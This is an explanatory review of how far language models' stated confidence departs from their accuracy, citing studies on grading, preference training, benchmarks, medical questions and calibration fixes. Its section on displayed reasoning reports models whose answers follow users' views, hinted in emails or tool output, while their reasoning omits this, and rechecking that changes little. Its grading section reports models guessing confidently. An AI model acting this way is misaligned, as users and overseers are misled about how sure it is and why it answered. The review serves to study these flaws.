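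Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that stated confidence reflects more than a readout of token probabilities. In Gemma 3 27B, token probabilities explained only about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. The researchers then transplanted activations from that position in a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The model had therefore evaluated its answer in some way before giving a rating.

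The two findings are compatible, because a model's stated confidence can reflect a real evaluation and still omit much of what its activations contain. The timing of the rating may also matter, since Kumaran and colleagues' model rated an answer already in its text, while Miao and Ungar's models gave their ratings before solving the problem.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages them from saying "I don't know", even if their activations contain a usable signal of doubt. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even a 1 in 365 chance of naming someone's birthday. This kind of grading also rewards exactness, because vague answers tend to score nothing. For example, a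 grader that expects "30 September" is unlikely to accept "sometime in autumn".

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the average score for answering by (1 − t) shows that it is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore scores highest on average by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The penalty for an error is 1 point if t is 0.5, 3 points if t is 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points if t is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.75, answering "250 mg" with a 40% chance of being right would score −1.4 on average, compared with zero for declining.

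Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they suspect that "I don't know" may still score lower on it than a fair answer containing false statements.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article about the same research, shows how much this kind of grading can hide. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of this table apply the two scoring rules to OpenAI's figures.

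| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1 point off per error | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini has higher accuracy than the newer model, though it made nearly three times as many errors. Under even the mildest of the three penalties for errors, it scores far lower. Both models score below zero, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

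The comparison does not prove that grading caused o4-mini to guess, because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI chose the example. OpenAI itself says that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. Benchmarks influence models indirectly, through developers who want their models to rank first.

Right-or-wrong grading can also enter training directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which a program checks each answer and gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The argument about guessing then applies to the reward used in training.

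Changing the reward may not be enough to undo the habit of sounding certain. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that also penalised the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. Its calibration error fell, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. They trace this to how rarely the model stated low confidence to begin with. Before this training, fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 50% in Qwen3-8B and two other models. A model learns from rewards only for what it writes, so one that almost never states low confidence gets few chances to learn when low confidence is appropriate.

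### Training on preferences

Developers also train chatbots on people's preferences. Human raters pick the better of two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If sounding sure raises an answer's score, the chatbot will learn to sound sure.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on two copies of each existing answer, one with a random confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with a random score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether raters had preferred or rejected the answer. The copies were otherwise identical, so only the attached confidence score can explain the difference.

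The chatbots changed in the direction expected from this bias. Leng and colleagues compared two models with their versions from before preference training. The earlier versions stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top. When the researchers ran standard preference training themselves, accuracy generally improved but calibration got worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning.

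Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a standard ranking, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and leaving others direct. Some preference for directness is reasonable when the answer is right, but all five models also favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6%.

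The evidence that the bias starts with human raters is weaker. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, a paper about training models to flatter users, cites earlier research for the claim that people tend to rate confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are correct. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty but offers no new data. Reward models learn from preference data, so raters are a likely source of the bias, but Leng and Fein and their colleagues tested only the reward models.

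AI judges can have the opposite bias and prefer answers that hedge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The most common hedges included "suggests" and "likely", which are normal in a careful description of a picture and quite different from "I'm not entirely sure". Still, the finding shows that preference training does not always penalize caution. The effect depends on who or what judges the answer and on how the answer expresses doubt.

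Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training also reduces some kinds of false statement, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A developer could therefore have good reason to use it even if it makes the remaining errors sound more certain.

### Citations, tables and coordinates

Details such as a title, a university and a year make a reference look as if somebody has checked it, but a model can generate them token by token, the same way it generates a dose. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and the last two answers named the wrong university. None had the right title or the right year, 2001.

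Fabrication is less common on well-covered subjects. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, mentions a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references on topics with broad scientific consensus were fabricated. This fits the argument about birthdays, since such topics appear often in the training text.

Many chatbots now search the web and link to real pages, which makes invented references less of a problem, but a real page can still be a bad source. Shao describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which summarises search results, cited as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. Vandeventer and colleagues point out that retrieval shows which documents a system found, but not how it got from them to the figure in its answer. A reader who follows the link may find a reliable report that doesn't contain the number.

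The format of tables and coordinates creates false precision. If a user asks for a table of ten drugs with the dose, half-life and failure rate of each, the model has thirty cells to fill, and it is usually more likely to write a number than to leave a cell empty. It may have seen some of the figures hundreds of times in training and others never, but all thirty will look alike. Map coordinates usually have several decimal places, and five decimal places of latitude specify a position to within about a metre. A model can give a building's latitude to five places even if it has learned only roughly where the building is.

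### Displayed reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often with remarks such as "let me double-check". This can improve the answer. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and correctly found one D. But readers may take the written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer and of checks the answer passed.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested how much each reasoning step matters. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded the answer and its probability. They tested three open models on maths, logic and science questions, keeping only cases in which the reasoning had clearly raised the model's confidence in its answer.

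The answer's probability usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. On average this happened around the middle of the reasoning, but it varied a lot between models. Gemma 4 often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the later text was hedging and rechecking, which barely changed the probability.

A genuine check of a correct answer would also leave it unchanged, so that alone does not show that the rechecking is a sham. Scalena and colleagues therefore altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they altered the same share after it.

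When the researchers altered half the numbers, the shares were 27% and 72%. The later text clearly mattered much less, but the answer still changed in 28% of runs when they altered that text, so the claim that these steps have "little to no influence" is somewhat too strong. The comparison was also uneven, because the model still had an intact copy of the early reasoning when the researchers corrupted the later part, but had no later text to use when they corrupted the early part.

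Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give displayed reasoning more credit in *Reasoning Theater*, a study of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the activations long before it appeared in the text. On hard science questions, they found signs of genuine reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the activations also shifted strongly towards a different answer. A visible change of mind is therefore better evidence of real doubt than a routine "let me double-check" that leaves the answer unchanged.

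Displayed reasoning can also leave out something that shaped the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models hints about a user's views, for example in the user's emails or notes. The models' answers often followed those views, but their reasoning included no decision to do so. In every model, this was more common when the hint came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message. If an official asks such a system for an assessment and the official's emails already favour one conclusion, the system could give that conclusion with reasoning that never mentions the emails.

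## How far stated confidence departs from accuracy

To check a language model's stated confidence, researchers ask it questions with known answers, have it give its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and compare those percentages with the share it gets right. Developers could easily do this too, but they seldom publish the results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, September 2026) reports a review of the technical documents for nine well-known models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The documents for each model give scores on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration.

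Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, whose questions and prompts vary. In some of their tests the models were extremely overconfident, while in others they were right more often than their stated confidence implied.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE), the measure that Guo and colleagues used for image classifiers, is

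ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the N answers fall into confidence group b (often 0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and accuracy_b and confidence_b are that group's accuracy and average stated confidence.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence stated for answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is the best possible result on both measures.

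Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 95% confidence every time, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one confidence group, so the calibration error is the gap between 95% and 70%, or 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared error. Each right answer contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one 0.95² = 0.9025, so the score is 0.27. If the model had stated 70% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.21.

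The remaining 0.21 arises because the model gave the same confidence to right and wrong answers. When a model states the same confidence c for every answer and a share a of them are right, the Brier score equals a(1 − a) + (c − a)². Only the second term measures miscalibration. It is zero when c equals a, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term depends only on accuracy, so a low Brier score does not prove good calibration. A model that is right 97% of the time and always says 80% scores 0.06, far better than the perfectly calibrated model that scores 0.21.

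Calibration error has a different weakness: errors can cancel within a group. Suppose half the answers in a group have 60% confidence and are all correct, while the other half have 100% confidence and only 60% are correct. Confidence and accuracy both average 80%, so the group's error is zero, although every stated confidence is 40 points off. Narrower groups would reveal this, but they contain fewer answers and give noisier estimates.

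One of the largest gaps on record comes from a test of whether a model can predict its own success in research mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly worded. The model then worked on the other 87 until 1 September and solved nine.

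| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The stated chances add up to about 54 solutions. The calibration error was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by saying 50% every time.

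The confidence scores were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or higher were solved, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the scores to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the attempt will succeed.

The way the researchers chose the problems probably widened the gap. They asked for 100 problems with at least even odds, and there may not have been that many. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates also tends to select overestimates. The experiment did not test how well the model would judge problems someone else chose.

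### The hard-easy effect

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) reports a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. They tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science, logic problems from the American law school admission test, SAT reading passages, judgments of whether a given answer was true, and estimates of a person's age at death. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

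That nine-point average hides large errors in both directions. This table compares the logic and reading questions for five of the models, with an average for all 11.

| Model | Logic: right | Logic: stated | Reading: right | Reading: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 89% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
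| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| All 11 models | 59% | 84% | 94% | 82% |

The models' average confidence was almost the same on both sets, although they got far more of the reading questions right. In the 1970s, psychologists found a similar pattern in people, who were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They call this the hard-easy effect. Difficulty depends on the model. The logic problems were easy for GPT-o3, which was underconfident on them by 15 points, while GPT-4o was overconfident by 50. The logic results are rough because only 86 questions remained after the researchers dropped those that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form.

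The two sets also differ in subject, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance comes from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, and the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the real chance was 92.0%.

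The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes too little with difficulty. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence, so the two must cross at some level of difficulty. A test with mostly easy questions can make a model look underconfident, one with mostly hard questions can make it look overconfident, and the right mixture can make it look well calibrated. Any single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the model.

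On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. The correlation between stated and real chances was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Some of this advantage may come from memorization. An AI judge found strong signs of the use of specific life-table values in about 71% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The hard-easy effect persisted in answers without such signs, but few of those answers came from these two models.

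Newer models can show the same pattern. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested flagship models from six companies in September 2026 on questions about financial documents. With only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. On an easier chart-reading quiz, it stated 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Testing it only on charts would have made it look almost perfectly calibrated.

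Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, averaged about 92% confidence on the documents and was right 89% of the time. On the charts it was underconfident, stating 89% and getting 97% right. The samples are small, with 41 document questions asked three times each. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which makes overconfidence look greater than it is. When Sánchez provisionally corrected the grading of the harder version, in which irrelevant files surrounded the evidence, the share of wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% to about 50%.

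### Rounded percentages

On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' stated confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. If models picked whole percentages evenly, only about a fifth would be multiples of 5%. Michael and colleagues attribute the habit to imitation of people, who also round their confidence to familiar numbers. By contrast, fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined were multiples of 5%.

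Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a figure by at most 2.5 points, much less than most of the gaps in these studies, so calling it a key flaw seems too harsh. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its LifeEval figures and had a calibration error of only 0.040, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded 18% and had an error of 0.025. Rounding can also reflect a model's precision more accurately, since extra digits would be unjustified for most of these models.

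A model's rounding also varies with the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a multiple of 5% every time it judged whether an answer was true. An unrounded percentage is therefore poor evidence that a model has calculated anything, although some of the unrounded percentages on LifeEval may have come from a remembered table.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The results date from July 2026. The questions are split equally among spatial reasoning, exact mathematics, the wording of well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times, and one human volunteer answered them once.

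| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
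| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, even though all of them were right more than half the time, because the penalty for their confidence in wrong answers outweighed the benefit of their accuracy.

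The paper's main finding is that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. The evidence that these two models differ in calibration is weak, because their Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and the difference in their calibration error is no larger than the variation between runs. GPT-5 Standard had a slightly lower calibration error than either, and the human had the lowest.

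Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both right about 69% of the time, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. Newer releases are not always better. Anthropic's Opus models improved with each version, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On the unknowable questions, the best models were underconfident. They usually stated 25% confidence but guessed right more than 25% of the time, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options, which may have encouraged models to give that number when they recognised a question as unknowable.

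### Ranges that are too narrow

A model can also express doubt by giving a range, such as "between 200 and 300 mg, with 95% confidence". If the ranges are well calibrated, about 95 in 100 contain the true value. Overprecision means giving ranges so narrow that fewer do.

In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer numerical questions from finance, medical and general-knowledge tests with ranges at five specified confidence levels, from 60% to 95%. A model that followed the instruction would give wider ranges at higher levels, and those ranges would contain the correct answer more often. These are the results for GPT-4o mini with the simplest prompt.

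| Questions | Captured at 60% requested | Captured at 80% requested | Captured at 95% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Medical | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| General knowledge | 69% | 68% | 67% |

The model gave much the same ranges whatever confidence level the researchers requested. That is the only reason its medical ranges at the 60% level contained the correct answer about 60% of the time, and its general-knowledge ranges were somewhat too wide. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only other model in the study, behaved similarly.

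Bahaj and colleagues also report a near-zero correlation between the requested confidence and the width of the range. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the true answers ran from large negative numbers into the trillions, and a few enormous ranges could have hidden any pattern in the rest. *LLMs are Overconfident*, published in October 2025, supports the broader finding with a different set of estimation problems. It reports that as the requested confidence rose, the share of ranges containing the true answer often levelled off well below the target.

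Both models in Bahaj and colleagues' study are now old. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about health, personality, jobs and pay. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and GPT-5.2 at 20.0%.

*QuantSightBench* (April 2026) found a much smaller shortfall when models could look up information before forecasting a quantity. Ranges that should have captured 90% of outcomes captured 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

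Access to information may explain some of the difference, but Hobor and colleagues found in a small side experiment that web search made the estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro worse. The wording of the questions may matter more. One question asked for the percentage of Germans with extremely high conscientiousness and a "95% confidence interval". The researchers wanted the model's whole uncertainty about the figure, but a statistician could take the phrase to mean the sampling error of a large survey, which is small. A model that read it that way would give a very narrow range.

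The two 2026 benchmarks also gave different results on whether more reasoning helps. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened to 0.121 at high effort. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit: extra reasoning generally widened the ranges, but they did not contain the true value significantly more often.

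### Medical questions

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All the models tended towards overconfidence, but model size made a large difference. The calibration error of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, exceeded 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o's was below 10. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.10. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

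GPT-4o looks much less trustworthy in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nurse licensing exam. It answered 166 of 237 questions correctly and gave a confidence score of 8 or more to all but five of its answers, including 67 of the 71 wrong ones. A nurse who accepted only the high-confidence answers would have been right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for accepting every answer. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was statistically significant but far too small to be useful.

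The more recent *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (August 2026) found mostly underconfidence, with one serious exception. The study varied how clearly a case pointed to a diagnosis. In most conditions the model was right every time and stated 75% to 85% confidence. But when a case combined moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease with conflicting signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, and its stated confidence still averaged 72.8% (76% when it was right and 70% when it was wrong).

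Nine trials are too few to establish an error rate, but they illustrate how a good average can mislead a doctor, who is most likely to want a second opinion on the ambiguous cases. A hospital that pooled all the trials would have concluded that the model's stated confidence was, if anything, too low.

### How much depends on the way researchers ask

The same model can appear well or badly calibrated depending on how researchers obtain its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) compared three methods on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first asked the model for a percentage, the second asked for a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and the third asked whether the answer was true and measured the probability of the token for "true". For the chat version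 of Llama 3.1 70B, the calibration error was 0.41 with percentages, 0.45 with phrases and 0.11 with the token probability.

These errors are larger than a user would normally see, because the researchers had the models rate all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones. To score the phrases, the researchers converted "very high" to 100% and "high" to 83%. A different conversion would have given a different error.

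The study's main experiment changed only who appeared to have given the answer, by placing it in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Across six open models, average confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn, by 16 points when measured with token probabilities, 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

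Most of those "own" answers were options that the researchers had attributed to the model, so the result might not apply to answers that a model chose itself. But the gap for percentages still averaged 16.5 points on a version of the test without set options. In some cases the percentage gap was small, at 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B on the multiple-choice test and under one point for Qwen3 30B on school mathematics.

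Researchers also disagree about whether token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that they were, but Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Michael and colleagues had the models reason before answering, which probably inflated the token probabilities. Reasoning first seems to have had the same effect on Miao and Ungar's maths problems.

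Most people who use a chatbot never ask for a percentage, so they have to judge its confidence from phrases such as "it is likely that". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether each model uses such phrases consistently, even if it uses them differently from people. Their May 2026 results cover 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For every sentence containing such a phrase, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured how often those answers agreed with the sentence. They then averaged the agreement for each phrase to give it a numerical value for each model and set of questions.

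The values predicted agreement fairly well on new questions of the same kind but less well on other kinds. For GPT-5, a phrase's value differed from the actual agreement by an average of 11 points within one set of questions and 26 points on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all had similar values, so they did little to separate more certain statements from less certain ones.

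Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set to another, though much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Agreement between samples is also not the same as accuracy. Even so, the results are evidence against using any fixed table to convert a model's phrases into percentages. A doctor who has learned from experience what "likely" means in a chatbot's answers about drug doses could badly misjudge what it means in answers about diagnoses.

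## Methods for correcting confidence, and where they fail

Developers can often bring a system's confidence closer to its accuracy without improving its answers. With most methods, they estimate the correction from cases with known answers, so the methods work best when new cases resemble those cases. Errors that a system repeats with high confidence are harder to correct because their confidence scores are similar to those of correct answers.

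### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one constant, the temperature (T), before softmax turns them into percentages. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. If T is 2, for example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the highest percentage falls from 94% to 74%. The classes stay in the same order, so the classifier's answers and accuracy don't change.

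To choose T, a developer needs the classifier's raw scores for labelled cases that it did not train on. A program then finds the value that gives the lowest average loss on those cases, which takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the calibration error of their 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction raised the same network's error to 25.49%, because it had about 10,000 numbers to fit and only 5,000 images to fit them on.

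Temperature scaling comes with no guarantee, and it makes the same correction to any two cases with the same raw scores. It therefore can't remove the hard-easy effect from a model that gives similar scores to easy and hard questions.

The method also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an older network gets wrong, the correction made ConvNeXt's calibration worse. It also worsened the calibration of EVA, another new network, on heavily corrupted photographs. This is probably because the correction and the change in photographs both raised these underconfident networks' confidence relative to their accuracy. The correction still helped two older networks on ImageNet-A.

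The correction may do nothing for networks that are already overconfident under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images, fitting T on 400 clear images from each dataset and then adding synthetic cloud. At the third of five cloud levels, the networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images had an average calibration error of 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Averaging several classifiers helped a little. A different type of classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

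The obvious remedy is to refit T on labelled cases from the new source. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) did this for models that screen text for signs of mental illness, using 625 Reddit posts and 286 Twitter posts. Retraining the models on labelled posts from the new platform restored discrimination much better than refitting T did. If developers have no new labels, they can sometimes give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this: the same input must still have the same chance of each label, and the old data must include every kind of new case. A hospital with a new scanner can't confirm the first condition without labelling some new scans.

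### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model that scores possible answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the usual procedure, which works like this with 99 calibration cases:

1. The developer sets aside 99 cases with known answers that played no part in training.
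2. For each case, a program calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct answer.
3. The program sorts the error scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. The general rule is to multiply the target rate by the number of cases plus one and round up, which here gives 0.9 × 100 = 90.
4. For a new case, the program works out the error score that each possible answer would have if it were correct. It returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

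If the threshold is 0.80, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. An image with class probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% gets the set {tank}, and one with 50%, 40% and 10% gets {tank, truck}.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof of the guarantee. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probability of any result.

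*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee of conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, not on whether the model is correct. A classifier that always assigned a probability of one third to each of three classes would return all three every time. Its sets would always contain the correct class but would not help anyone identify it.

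The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a method can meet it and still do badly for one group. Suppose 10% of patients have a rare form of a disease. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the other patients but only 45% of this group, the overall rate is still 90%. Even a model that makes the same confident error on every rare case can meet the target. The developer can calculate a separate threshold for each group, but each group then needs its own calibration cases. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a set with one diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right, although a doctor could easily read it that way.

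Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, as *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. A hospital has only one such set, and *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the set's size determines how stable the achieved coverage is. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, one hospital's long-run coverage would usually fall between about 83% and 95%. With 999 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

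Distribution shift removes the guarantee. If a classifier assigns 94% probability to the wrong class on an image from a new sensor, the prediction set will contain only that class, because the threshold was set using images from the old sensor. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) derives weaker guarantees for some non-exchangeable data, in which the guaranteed coverage is the target rate minus a penalty. These guarantees help only if someone can bound the penalty, which is difficult without labelled cases from the new source.

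If a system has three stages and each separately meets a 90% target, all three sets might contain the truth in only 70% of cases, because the stages may fail on different cases. *PASC* (2026) proposes a version of the method that covers all the stages of a language-model system jointly, although it too assumes exchangeability.

### Abstention

With abstention, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and a person handles the other cases. Europe's draft annex on AI in drug manufacture includes a version of this rule. A higher threshold reduces errors among the answered cases but leaves more cases for people to handle.

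Suppose a perfectly calibrated diagnostic model handles 1,000 cases. It gives 99% confidence to 400 of them, 85% to 300, 60% to 200 and 50% to 100.

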